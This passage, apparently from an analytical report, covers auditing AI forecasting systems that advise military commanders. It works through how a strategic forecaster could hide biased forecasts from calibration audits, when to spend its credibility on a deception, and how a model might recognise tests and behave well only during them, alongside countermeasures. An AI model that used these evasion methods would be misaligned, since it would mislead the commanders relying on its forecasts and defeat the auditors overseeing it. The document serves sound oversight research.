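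Backtests are often easy to recognise, because their questions concern dates long past or their prompts include an instruction to ignore what the model knows. Models are also becoming better at noticing tests in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. That finding doesn't concern forecasting. A model that recognises a test may try to mislead its evaluators or may just take more care, but either way, its bias in the test may differ from its bias when advising a commander.

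An auditor can make a backtest resemble live forecasting more closely, but the only way to check whether the bias it finds carries over is to compare it with the bias in live forecasts. Even with unlimited backtest questions, detecting a five-percentage-point difference between the two biases takes about 618 live outcomes for forecasts near 50%, as many as an audit without a backtest would need.

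## How much bias a strategic forecaster could hide

A military auditor may never have enough live outcomes to detect a five-point bias. An honest system's errors don't depend on how few outcomes the auditor has, but a strategic forecaster could choose which forecasts to bias, and by how much, so that the audit would probably miss it. The figures below assume that outcomes are independent, and correlated outcomes would let the forecaster hide more bias.

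### A constant lean

For n forecasts near 50%, a lean of δ moves the average of the residual test's Z to −2δ√n. If δ is 0.5/√n, that average is −1, and Z falls below the −1.645 cut-off 26% of the time, so a forecaster with this lean would escape about three audits in four. Halving the lean would cut the chance of being caught to 13%.

| Resolved forecasts | Lean with a 26% chance of detection | Total overstatement |
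|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 2.5 successes |
| 100 | 5 points | 5 successes |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 10 successes |
| 2,500 | 1 point | 25 successes |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 50 successes |

The last column, nδ, is how many more successes the reports imply than the evidence supports. Random variation in the number of successes grows with √n, so the total overstatement it can hide grows at the same rate, even though the overstatement in each forecast must shrink.

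A forecaster can hide much more bias when its users keep separate records. If fifty staffs use the same system and each audits its own 100 forecasts, each audit has a 26% chance of detecting a five-point lean, and the forecasts overstate the total number of successes by 250. One audit of all 5,000 forecasts would almost certainly detect that lean. To keep the chance of detection at 26% in the combined audit, the forecaster would have to cut the lean to 0.7 points, which would reduce the total overstatement to 35 successes.

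### Bias confined to important cases

A forecaster can do more with the same total bias by concentrating it on the most important forecasts. Suppose a system makes 1,000 forecasts near 50% and overstates only the ten most important, by 15 points each. The expected number of successes is then 1.5 lower than the sum of the reported probabilities. The standard deviation of that number is √(1,000 × 0.25) = 15.8, so the bias moves the average of Z by only 1.5/15.8 = 0.095. The overall test flags this system 6% of the time, compared with 5% for an unbiased system.

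An auditor who tests only those ten forecasts removes the noise from the other 990. The standard deviation falls to √(10 × 0.25) = 1.58, the average of Z moves by 0.95, and the power rises to 24%. These are normal approximations, but the exact probabilities are similar. If the auditor flags the system when two or fewer of the ten operations succeed, the false-alarm rate is 5.5% and the power is 26%.

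A test would need about 69 important forecasts with the same bias to reach 80% power. If ten in every thousand forecasts are important, the system would have to make 6,900 forecasts in total. A test of all forecasts together would have to detect an average bias of only 0.15 points, which would take nearly 690,000 forecasts.

An auditor who doesn't know which ten forecasts to test is less likely to detect the bias. If the auditor divides the 1,000 forecasts into 100 groups of ten and splits the 5% false-alarm rate among them, each group is tested at the 0.05% level. When every forecast is 50%, even ten failures out of ten have a probability of about 0.1%, which is above that threshold, so no result could raise the alarm.

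### Bias that leaves the forecasts calibrated

The forecaster could also offset bias in a few forecasts with small opposite errors in the rest. If it overstates ten forecasts by 15 points and understates the other 990 by about 0.15 points each, the average bias is zero. The overall test then has at most a 5% chance of flagging the forecaster, which is its false-alarm rate, no matter how many such batches the auditor collects.

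Offsetting can even defeat a test that checks each reported probability separately. Suppose a system forecasts 62% for two equally large groups of operations, one with a true success probability of 57% and the other with 67%. The operations succeed 62% of the time on average, so the forecasts are calibrated. But a commander with a 60% threshold approves all of them, including the half that the commander would have rejected if the forecasts had been honest. Understating the better operations doesn't change the commander's decisions, because they would have been approved anyway.

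Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, work out how far an expert can skew its forecasts and still pass a calibration test. Their expert knows the true probability of each event and wants to influence a decision-maker. The decision-maker knows nothing about the process that generates the events, compares past forecasts with outcomes, and takes new forecasts at face value as long as the expert passes the test. The game goes on forever, the test's tolerance for error shrinks to zero, and the penalty for failing the test outweighs anything the expert could gain by failing.

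Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, the expert can only merge true probabilities into averages. It can report 62% for an equal mixture of 57% and 67% cases, but not for 57% cases alone. In their example of a financial website, the true chance that the market is in a good state is always 5% or 95%. The site benefits from vague forecasts, which keep users on it longer, but also from a reputation for precision. For some values of these two benefits, its best strategy among those that are calibrated is to report 15% or 85%. Eight-ninths of the 15% reports are for days when the true chance is 5%, and one-ninth are for days when it is 95%, which averages 15%.

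The bias can be severe in the military case. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 70%, their average is 60%. A system that reports 60% for every plan is perfectly calibrated, and the commander approves every plan, although the evidence supports approving only half. To detect this bias, an auditor needs information other than the reported probability, such as the type of operation, to separate the weaker plans from the stronger ones. Testing the 57% cases alone would then take about 580 outcomes, as before.

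The theorem assumes unlimited data and an expert who knows the true probabilities exactly. Neither assumption holds for real systems, but a short audit also lets more bias pass than the theorem's audit does.

### When to use a deception

Political scientists and economists have long studied the timing of deception. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asked when a government should use a resource such as a double agent or a broken code, since using it may reveal it. In his model, a rational actor faces a series of events whose stakes vary but don't depend on whether the actor uses the resource. The best policy is to save the resource until the stakes pass a threshold.

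Axelrod illustrates this with a dice game. His figures fit a game in which the player either takes a roll, collecting twice its number in dollars, or pays its number in dollars to pass and roll again. On average, the player earns $7 by taking the first roll and $8.25, the most possible, by waiting for a three or higher, but loses $3 by holding out for a six. Because waiting costs money, the player should use the resource on a moderately good roll rather than hold out for the best one.

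An AI system's credibility is a similar resource, but each use puts less of it at risk. A single deception may expose a double agent, whereas a forecast of 62% instead of 57% reveals almost nothing, whatever the outcome. The forecaster therefore has less reason to wait, and the threshold should be lower. Axelrod also notes that if the resource may be lost over time, long gaps between events favour using it early. This applies to a system that developers will soon replace, unless its successor shares its aims.

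Joel Sobel's 1985 model explains how an adviser acquires credibility. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes it as a repeated game in which messages don't directly affect payoffs. The decision-maker doesn't know whether the adviser shares their interests or has opposite ones, but learns the truth after each decision and revises their opinion of the adviser. Sobel assumes that an adviser who shares the decision-maker's interests always tells the truth. An adviser with opposite interests sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation, and sometimes lies to exploit it. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the adviser in such models usually builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys the trust.

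That last step depends on the lie being exposed. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose information is unreliable. An honest adviser is then sometimes wrong, so a wrong statement doesn't prove dishonesty, and an opportunist can manipulate a market repeatedly without being fully found out. Probabilistic forecasts resemble this model more than Sobel's.

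Both theories suggest that a good record on routine forecasts is weak evidence of honesty on important ones. Staff who trust a new system with small decisions before large ones still limit their early losses. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) found that growing stakes can sustain honest communication when the possible conflict of interest is large. The result doesn't transfer directly, because in their model the person receiving the advice has the hidden motive. But the biased party has a reason to behave well early on because larger stakes lie ahead, so good behaviour then can't show how it will act at the end.

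### How a forecaster without knowledge can pass

A separate line of theory seems even more discouraging. Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011) reviews results that began with their 1998 proof that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test. A forecaster who knows how often it rains can easily pass by always reporting that figure. More surprisingly, some method passes without that knowledge for any sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent chooses each outcome after studying all the earlier forecasts.

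The proof imagines a game between the forecaster and Nature, in which the forecaster tries to keep calibration error low and Nature tries to raise it:

1. Suppose Nature had to announce in advance the probabilities it would use to choose outcomes. The forecaster could calculate the chance of each event and round it to, say, the nearest percentage point. Over a long enough sequence, its calibration error would be tiny.
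2. The game has a finite number of strategies, and one side's loss is the other's gain. The minimax theorem says that in such games, if players may choose at random among their strategies, going second brings no advantage.
3. The forecaster must therefore have a randomised strategy that does equally well without Nature's announcement, whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends beyond calibration tests. If a test gives a result after a fixed number of outcomes and is likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with the same probability by using some randomised strategy. Wojciech Olszewski, Sandroni and Eran Shmaya extended this to tests with unlimited data, as long as the tests use only the forecasts actually made.

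Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg avoided this problem by requiring a complete theory, which states what the forecaster would predict after every possible history. Their test assigns each theory a small set of infinite outcome sequences that is certain to contain the true one if the theory is right. The theory fails if the actual sequence is outside the set. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed another test that ignorant forecasters can't reliably pass.

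Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that, even against these tests, an ignorant forecaster can choose any number of outcomes in advance and probably avoid rejection for that long. A test stopped after 1,000 outcomes is a finite test, and they had already shown that an ignorant forecaster can pass any finite test that will probably accept the truth, even one that examines the complete theory. An auditor can do better by ruling out some theories beforehand. In one of their examples, the auditor rejects any theory that gives nearly even odds too often, and passes the rest only if they make the observed outcomes much more probable than coin-flipping would. An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of surviving that test beyond a fixed number of outcomes.

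These theorems concern a forecaster who has no knowledge, wants only to pass, and must follow a randomised strategy when reporting. They don't show that an AI system could hide a five-point lean indefinitely. An informed forecaster who wants to promote an operation has to shift particular reports, and a constant shift makes it fail calibration in the long run. Jain and Perchet's model is closer to the auditor's problem. In it, an expert can pass the test without knowledge, but knowledge lets the expert gain more from passing.

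### Whether calibration measures reward honesty

An honest forecaster can also score worse than a dishonest one. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with events in groups of three. The first is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always happens. An honest forecaster who knows this reports 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 groups, the number of heads will typically differ from 50 by about four, and most calibration measures penalise the difference.

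A dishonest forecaster can avoid the penalty. After a head, it reports 50% for the second event, which it knows won't happen. After a tail, it reports 50% for the third event, which it knows will happen. The 50% forecasts in each group then consist of one success and one failure, so the calibration error is zero.

Haghtalab and colleagues found that under expected calibration error, distance from calibration and several other measures, a forecaster can score better by balancing out its past errors than by reporting honestly. Proper scoring rules don't have this weakness, but they give even perfect forecasts a penalty that grows with the number of events, so they don't measure calibration alone. They propose averaging the calibration error over random subsets of the outcomes. A forecaster can't balance its past errors in every subset at once, so honest reporting always comes within a constant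 factor of the best possible score.

The residual test has the same weakness as the older measures. A system that has overstated several forecasts can understate later ones until the errors cancel out. The new measure gives a forecaster that cares only about its calibration score less reason to do this, but it doesn't remove the incentive to bias a forecast to influence the decision.

### Is an undetectable bias too small to matter?

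For a constant lean, it is partly true that an audit misses only biases too small to do much harm. Suppose n plans are spread evenly between 50% and 70%, with a threshold of 60% and the payoffs from the commander's example, and assume generously that the auditor learns how every plan would have turned out. A lean of δ changes 5nδ decisions, and each change loses on average 1.25δ times the value of a success, for a total loss of 6.25nδ² successes. If δ is 0.5/√n, the total is about 1.6 successes, whether the audit covers 100 plans or 10,000.

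Less reassuringly, the number of changed decisions rises from 25 over 100 plans to 250 over 10,000, all from waiting to acting. A forecaster that favoured action for its own sake would gain more from a longer audit, while the commander's loss stayed the same. If many commanders kept separate records, each would suffer that loss.

The objection fails for the other kinds of bias. If the system reports 60% for every plan, its forecasts stay calibrated, but 6.25 successes are lost per 100 plans, however many there are. If the bias is confined to important cases, detection depends on the number of outcomes and harm depends on the stakes, which can vary independently. Suppose a system reports 62% for ten operations when the evidence supports 47%, so that each approval loses about a third of the value of a success. That loss is small for ten supply runs and large for ten assaults, but the test has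 the same power in both cases.

Foster and Vohra describe a similar problem in finance. Fund managers can use derivatives to produce good returns for long periods while concealing a risk of rare, very large losses. They score well on standard performance measures until one of those losses occurs.

### Weighting the audit by stakes

An auditor can give important forecasts more influence by multiplying each residual by a weight w:

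Z = Σw(y − p) / √Σw²p(1 − p)

The false-alarm rate stays close to 5% if the auditor sets the weights before seeing the outcomes and no small group of forecasts dominates the total. In the next table, ten forecasts again have a 15-point bias, and each of the other 990 has a weight of 1.

| Weight on each important forecast | Power against the 15-point bias | Power against a five-point lean on all 1,000 |
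|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 94% |
| 10 | 17% | 79% |
| 100 | 24% | 15% |

No weighting can raise the first figure much above 24%, because the information about those ten cases comes only from their own outcomes. Heavy weights also make the test worse at detecting a constant lean, so an auditor should run both a weighted and an unweighted test and split the 5% false-alarm rate equally between them.

Weighting forecasts by importance makes offsetting much harder. If each important forecast has a weight of 100, the forecaster would have to understate the 990 routine forecasts by about 15 points each to cancel the bias in the important ones, and a separate test of the routine forecasts would almost certainly detect that. If the weights match the stakes, the forecaster also can't gain by moving its bias to cases that are weighted too lightly for their importance. People outside the system should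 set the weights, but they may misjudge which decisions the forecaster cares about.

Even a weak test may deter a forecaster if the penalty for failing is large enough. The ten biased forecasts raise the chance of failing the overall test by about one percentage point, so the penalty would have to be more than 90 times the forecaster's gain to deter the bias. They raise the chance of failing a test of those ten alone by 19 points, so a penalty of just over five times the gain would be enough. This reasoning assumes that replacement or retraining is a penalty for the system, which an auditor can't take for granted.

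Axelrod suggests another approach in a footnote on treaties. If negotiators divide a withdrawal into stages with roughly equal stakes, no stage offers a special reason to cheat. A commander could similarly divide some operations into phases and ask for a new forecast before each. This would produce more outcomes and lower the stakes of each forecast, but some decisions, such as whether to launch a surprise attack, can't be divided.

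### Unannounced tests and uncertain outcomes

A forecaster can hide bias by making its errors cancel out across all its forecasts, but it can't do this within a subgroup it doesn't know the auditor will test. Keeping the subgroup criteria secret therefore helps, though the auditor should still record the subgroups before any outcomes arrive.

Keeping the test secret gives an auditor only limited protection. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, so Sandroni's result still applies if the forecaster knows how likely each test is. If the forecaster doesn't know this, secrecy may help the auditor. In a two-outcome example by Olszewski and Sandroni, an ignorant forecaster who correctly predicts the auditor's choice can pass with a probability close to 3/8, while an auditor who correctly predicts the forecaster's strategy can limit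 that probability to 2/8. An informed system also has the advantage that it can usually tell from the question how important the case is.

The forecaster may also not know which forecasts will resolve. Suppose an auditor can establish the outcomes of only 100 forecasts in 1,000. If the forecaster can predict which 100, it can bias the other 900 freely. If the auditor chooses them at random after the forecaster has reported, any biased forecast might be among them. The auditor would still have only a 26% chance of detecting a constant bias of five points, but the forecaster could no longer put larger biases in forecasts it knew would go unchecked. The auditor should check every high-stakes case and sample only the routine ones.

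Random selection doesn't help with forecasts that can never resolve, such as those for plans the commander rejected. The forecaster's uncertainty doesn't create evidence either. If only three of the ten important forecasts resolve and all three operations fail, an honest system reporting 50% for each would have seen the same result one time in eight.

Auditors' suspicion can also distort honest advice. In Morris's own model, a good adviser shares the decision-maker's interests, while a bad one always wants a higher action, such as a larger commitment of troops. Bad advisers recommend the higher action more often, so recommending it damages an adviser's reputation even when the recommendation proves right. A good adviser who wants to be heard in future may therefore recommend too low an action. If advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice carries no information.

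An honest system under a one-sided audit for overstatement would have a similar incentive if its developers trained it to avoid alarms. If it understated each of 100 forecasts near 50% by 3.4 points, its chance of a false alarm would fall from 5% to 1%. The commander would then turn down some operations that the evidence supported.

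## Checks that do not wait for outcomes

A strategic forecaster can hide bias because outcomes vary so much by chance. Two forecasts of the same event usually vary much less, so an auditor can detect bias in days instead of years by comparing forecasts. But most of these comparisons don't show which forecast is wrong.

### Comparing the system with a panel

Suppose a staff wants to compare an AI system with a reference panel, a group of experienced officers who forecast the same events. The auditor could proceed as follows:

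1. Draw a random sample of questions that the system has already answered in live use, and restate them so that a higher probability always favours action.
2. Give the panel the information the system had, but not the system's forecasts, which might influence the officers' estimates.
3. Subtract the panel's average forecast from the system's forecast on each question.
4. Test whether the average difference is above zero.

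The earlier sample-size formula still applies, with the standard deviation of these differences in place of that of the outcomes. Assuming the differences have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting an average gap of five points takes 6.18 × (10/5)², or about 25 shared questions. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it takes about 100. Detecting the same bias from outcomes takes 618 questions when the probabilities are near 50%, because those outcomes have a standard deviation of about 50 points. The shared questions should also cover different subjects, because if all 25 concern one war, a single misjudgement by the panel could produce the whole gap.

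Comparing forecasts with a panel's also reduces how much a strategic forecaster can bias its forecasts without being detected. An audit of 100 resolved forecasts misses a five-point lean about three times in four. If the auditor instead compares 100 forecasts with those of an unbiased panel, a lean has to be as small as one point to be missed that often.

A gap between an AI's forecast and the market price on a single question may reflect better information rather than bias. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a bet based on Gemini 3's forecast that Dallas would get no more than two inches of rain in January 2026. The bet returned 1,900%, which the paper attributes to weather-service data that the market price did not fully reflect.

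But better information can't explain an average gap between the system and the panel over many independent questions. If 57% of operations succeed, any unbiased forecaster's forecasts average 57%, no matter how much it knows about each operation. A lasting average gap therefore means that the system, the panel, or both are biased. This reasoning fails if the auditor picks questions on which the system's forecasts were high, because random error inflates those forecasts, as it does for the plans a commander picks.

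### Errors that the panel shares

The average gap between the system's forecasts and the panel's estimates the system's bias minus the panel's. If the gap is five points and the auditor has no more reason to trust the panel than the system, the best guess is that the system is 2.5 points too high and the panel 2.5 points too low. Suppose instead that the auditor knows nothing in advance about the system, but knows that the biases of such panels average zero, with a standard deviation of three points. The system's bias then has a 95% chance of lying between about −1 and +11 points. Asking more questions would not narrow this range, because it comes from uncertainty about the panel's bias.

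Comparing the system with the panel can't reveal a bias that they share. For example, the officials in Friedman's survey and GPT-5.4 both tended to overstate the probability of whichever possibility a question mentioned. If a staff asked both for the chance that an assault would succeed, both might answer five percentage points too high, leaving no gap between their answers.

Panels of other AI models are cheaper, but their errors are correlated. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports forecasts by four leading models for all 104 matches. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. All four were wrong in eight matches, and each time they had all backed the favourite.

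Each model's probabilities also had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by betting odds. Gemini mentioned the odds in only 12% of its explanations, so a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether its opinion is independent. Forecasts that correlate highly with the market can still be systematically biased. A system that added five points to every market price would have a perfect correlation with the market, so the auditor has to test the average gap between the forecasts and the market prices.

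### Cross-calibration

When some outcomes are available, a second forecaster can make them more useful. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a cross-calibration test, which groups events by the forecasts of everyone being tested. Suppose one forecaster gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of the periods with these forecasts, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster must eventually fail the test.

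This test can detect biases that ordinary calibration tests miss. For example, a system might report 62% for every case when half have a 57% chance and half have a 67% chance. If a panel can tell the two kinds apart, the auditor can split the outcomes by the panel's forecast and find that the system is five points too high for the first kind and five points too low for the second. Reversing the sign of the residuals in the second group lets the auditor combine both groups into one test, which needs about 580 outcomes.

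An ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test when tested alone, but Feinberg and Stewart prove that it usually can't pass their test when an informed forecaster, one that knows the true probabilities, takes it too. The informed forecaster is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. An ignorant one fails unless the process generating the events belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense. If every forecaster is ignorant, a stricter version of the test fails all but one of them for nearly all sequences of outcomes, though it may also fail some informed forecasters.

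The result for ignorant forecasters assumes that they don't coordinate any random choices in their forecasts. Feinberg and Stewart note that if they did, they could behave like a single forecaster and all pass. Two versions of one AI model may come close to coordinating in this way without communicating. If their forecasts are nearly identical, the auditor has no disagreements to examine, and the test becomes an ordinary calibration test.

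Grouping outcomes by several forecasters' probabilities leaves few outcomes in each group. With two forecasters and ten forecast levels for each, 1,500 outcomes split into 100 groups would average only 15 per group. Strähl and Ziegel (2017), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, avoid this division with regression tests that check whether the other forecasts help explain a forecaster's errors. They designed the tests for forecasts of quantities such as inflation, but also define cross-calibration for yes-or-no events. A forecaster is cross-calibrated if its probability is still correct once the auditor knows everyone else's.

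### Choosing between two forecasters

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, use a simpler test to compare two forecasters. The auditor multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened, and trusts the one with the larger product. The ratio of the two products equals the capital from the betting test when the second forecaster is the rival.

If one of the two forecasters knows the true probabilities, this test can identify that forecaster as reliably as the auditor likes within a fixed number of outcomes. It may fail when the other's forecasts are almost always close to the true probabilities, but choosing the wrong forecaster then does little harm.

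The comparison is much less useful if neither forecaster is informed. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives an example in which the chance of rain is always 50%, but one forecaster always reports 60% and another always reports 10%. After ten days, five of them rainy, the product of the probabilities the first forecaster gave to what happened is 135 times the second's. The paper's test would rank the first forecaster at 0.993 out of 1, although its forecasts are ten percentage points too high. An AI system may likewise beat a poor panel and still be biased.

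### Coherence checks

An auditor can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, without needing outcomes or a second forecaster. For example, the probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 100%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They generated sets of logically related questions, asked each question separately, and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning by betting against the answers. A set failed if the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The table shows four of the rules, with results for questions from forecasting sites. The last column gives the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score (lower is better) across the forecasters tested.

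| Rule | Sets that OpenAI's o1-mini failed | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite total 100% | 58% | 0.60 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 56% | 0.57 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 0.51 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 41% | 0.92 |

More coherent forecasters therefore tended to be more accurate, but not for every rule or every set of questions. On questions written from news articles, the correlation was still 0.71 for the last rule but −0.36 for the first, so forecasters that broke the first rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested only a limited selection of forecasters.

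Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test all the rules at once for a given set of events. They asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. One model gave 40% to one range, 38.3% to the range next to it, and 81.7% to the two combined. A bettor who bought the two parts and sold the combination would profit whatever the stock did. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the total stake across models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

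These checks can catch a system that biases only its answer to the question a commander asks. If it reports a 62% chance of success to the commander and a 43% chance of failure to someone else, the two add up to 105% instead of 100%. The auditor needs many such pairs, because ordinary answers are also inconsistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster whose average squared error on such pairs was 0.047, which means the totals typically missed 100% by about 22 points. If these misses were random, detecting an average excess of five points would take about 115 pairs.

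Even a total clearly above 100% would not show intent. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that a model called Jev gave probabilities totaling 114% to three possibilities, exactly one of which had to be true. The paper attributes this to Jev's tendency to agree too readily with any single statement it is asked about.

### Why a coherent bias passes

A system that gives an assault a 62% chance of success and a 38% chance of failure is coherent, even if the correct figures are 57% and 43%. Asking more detailed questions doesn't necessarily reveal the bias. Suppose the assault succeeds if and only if a bridge is intact, which has an 80% chance, and the garrison then surrenders, which has a 71% chance. The correct chance of success is about 57%. A system that also gives the bridge an 80% chance but estimates the chance of surrender at 77.5% gets 62%, and its answers are still coherent.

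The detailed questions do limit where the bias can be. If engineers confirm that 80% is right for the bridge, any error must be in the forecast of surrender, and the auditor can ask a panel about that alone.

More extreme errors can be coherent too. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. According to Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes three of their ten checks, including the first two in the table.

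Making forecasts coherent doesn't necessarily correct them. Suppose a system reports 67% for success and 43% for failure, when the correct probabilities are 57% and 43%. Subtracting five points from each forecast gives 62% and 38%, which are coherent but still biased towards success. Yuan and colleagues compared two methods that removed every coherence violation they measured. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while having a language model without special training reconcile them worsened it by 4.0%. Their own method, which trains a model to examine the reasoning behind related forecasts, improved the score by 9.3% but left some violations.

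Developers can also train models to be more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several successful attempts, and coherence can improve even when it isn't the goal. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast reduced the profit available to a bettor by 15%, although the model became less consistent about events and their opposites. Future systems may therefore pass more of these checks without being less biased.

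### Exchanging the countries

An auditor can look for favouritism by describing the same situation twice, with the countries exchanged. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) did this with 61 templates for violations of international law, such as war crimes and acts of aggression. They asked seven models to classify each act, rate its severity, and defend each side, which produced 5,600 pairs of prompts. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each pair of answers from 0 (equal treatment) to 15 (very unequal treatment).

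Long answers to the same question always differ somewhat, so the study used a baseline of invented countries and pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Every model treated countries in conflict or political tension less equally than the baseline pairs, by 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B and up to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

Much of the Qwen model's unequal treatment came from rejecting the scenario. In 22% of the pairs with conflict or tension, it rejected the premise for only one of the two countries, for example by calling the events factually wrong. Excluding refusals and rejected premises lowered its score on these pairs from 4.96 to 3.27. A forecasting audit should also record refusals, because a system that declines to estimate the chance of failure still influences the decision.

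*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) used the method to find where such favouritism begins, comparing seven small models before and after post-training on 79 scenarios and 28 pairs of countries. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. Each model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that favoured a country would change its answer between the two questions, while one that just preferred the first option would not. The study based its main results on the 31 scenarios that usually passed this check.

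Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, with log-odds of −0.15. Afterwards its log-odds were +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, though chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether any developer intended this, and they note that the models may have had preferences before post-training that the questions didn't bring out.

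Neither study asked for probabilities of future events. Adapting the method to forecasts is harder because two real armies differ, so swapping their names may rightly change the chance that an attack succeeds. The scenario therefore has to specify the forces, terrain and supplies so fully that the names add nothing. Plain letters may be safer than invented names, because Bladon and Bent found that Qwen favoured the invented country of Zhaodong over Bretherland.

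If a system overstates one side's chances by five points and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 25 pairs are enough to detect the bias. But exchanging the countries won't reveal a bias that overstates every attacker's chances equally. To look for it, an auditor could keep the countries fixed and change what depends on the answer. In one version, the commander is about to decide whether to attack, and in the other, the commander has already decided and a historian wants the estimate for the record. An honest system should give the same probability in both versions, but one that shifts its forecasts to influence decisions has a reason to do so only in the first.

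### Exercises with known odds

In an exercise, the auditor can set the true probability. Suppose an assault succeeds if at least two of three columns reach the objective, and each independently has a 55% chance of reaching it. The chance that exactly two arrive is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8%, and the chance that all three do is 0.55³, or 16.6%, so the assault has a 57.5% chance of success. If the system reports 62.5%, the auditor can calculate that its forecast is five points too high without waiting for an outcome.

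A capable model would simply calculate this answer, so the exercise would test its arithmetic more than its judgement. A more realistic version could hide the odds in intelligence reports. The auditor decides that 40% of garrisons are weak, and that a source reports weakness in 60% of the weak ones and 30% of the strong ones. When the source reports weakness, the correct probability is

0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 57%

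The auditor can then write the file as an ordinary briefing, with the source's past record spread over several documents. For more complicated battles, the auditor can run a simulation 10,000 times and count the successes, which gives the chance of success to within about one percentage point.

These exercises measure bias directly because the auditor knows the true probability, q. They can detect a coherent bias, a bias shared with a panel, and a bias towards any attacker. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 25 exercises are enough to reveal a five-point bias. The stock forecasts in Andrews and Sarkar's study could not measure bias this way, because the logical relations between the events were known but the events' true probabilities were not.

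An invented battle leaves out much of what makes real forecasts hard. A system that overstates success because its training data contained exaggerated combat reports may show no bias when the file states how reliable each source is. As with a backtest, any bias that appears may differ from the bias in live forecasts.

### Combining the checks

These methods are most useful for deciding where to spend scarce outcomes. Suppose a system's live forecasts fall into 20 classes, such as river crossings and night raids, and it overstates the chance of success in just one. An auditor who uses only outcomes has to search all 20 classes, each at the stricter 0.25% level. Alternatively, the auditor could proceed as follows:

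1. Ask a panel to forecast a sample from every class, and run tests with exchanged countries or known odds on the same kinds of operation.
2. Choose the class with the clearest sign of overstatement.
3. Write down a single hypothesis, for example that the system overstates the chance of success in river crossings, before looking at any outcomes.
4. Run the residual test on that class alone, at the 5% level.

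The next table compares the two approaches for forecasts near 50%, assuming the panel is unbiased and the differences between its forecasts and the system's have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| | Five-point bias in one class | 15-point bias in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes needed to search all 20 classes | 26,600 | 2,960 |
| Panel questions needed to find the class | 1,140 | 200 |
| Outcomes needed to test that class | 618 | 69 |

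Each stage has 80% power, so the chance of passing both is about 64%. The panel still greatly reduces the number of outcomes needed, and it helps even when the staff has too few for a reliable test. With 30 resolved river crossings, an auditor would detect a 15-point bias about half the time if they had named that class in advance, but about 12% of the time if they had searched all 20 classes.

The outcomes can come from old records, as long as nobody consulted those outcomes when choosing the class. The auditor should still find out why the panel disagreed. If the officers knew that the enemy had just bought better artillery but the system lacked this information, river crossings might fail more often than forecast for that reason, and the remedy would be to supply the information.

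### When the system recognises a check

The main objection to these methods is that a system might recognise a check and behave well only during it. This is a serious problem for checks that use exercises or swap countries, because newer models are better at detecting tests. If these checks show no bias, an auditor learns little about a forecaster that might be behaving strategically, but any bias they reveal is still informative.

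The closest evidence comes from Bladon and Bent, who told Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible. Its preference for China fell by 56% when they asked which country had acted more justifiably, and by 36% when they asked which had acted less justifiably, so a large part of the bias remained. But this was a small, older model following an instruction, and a stronger model whose own goal was to hide its preferences might hide them completely.

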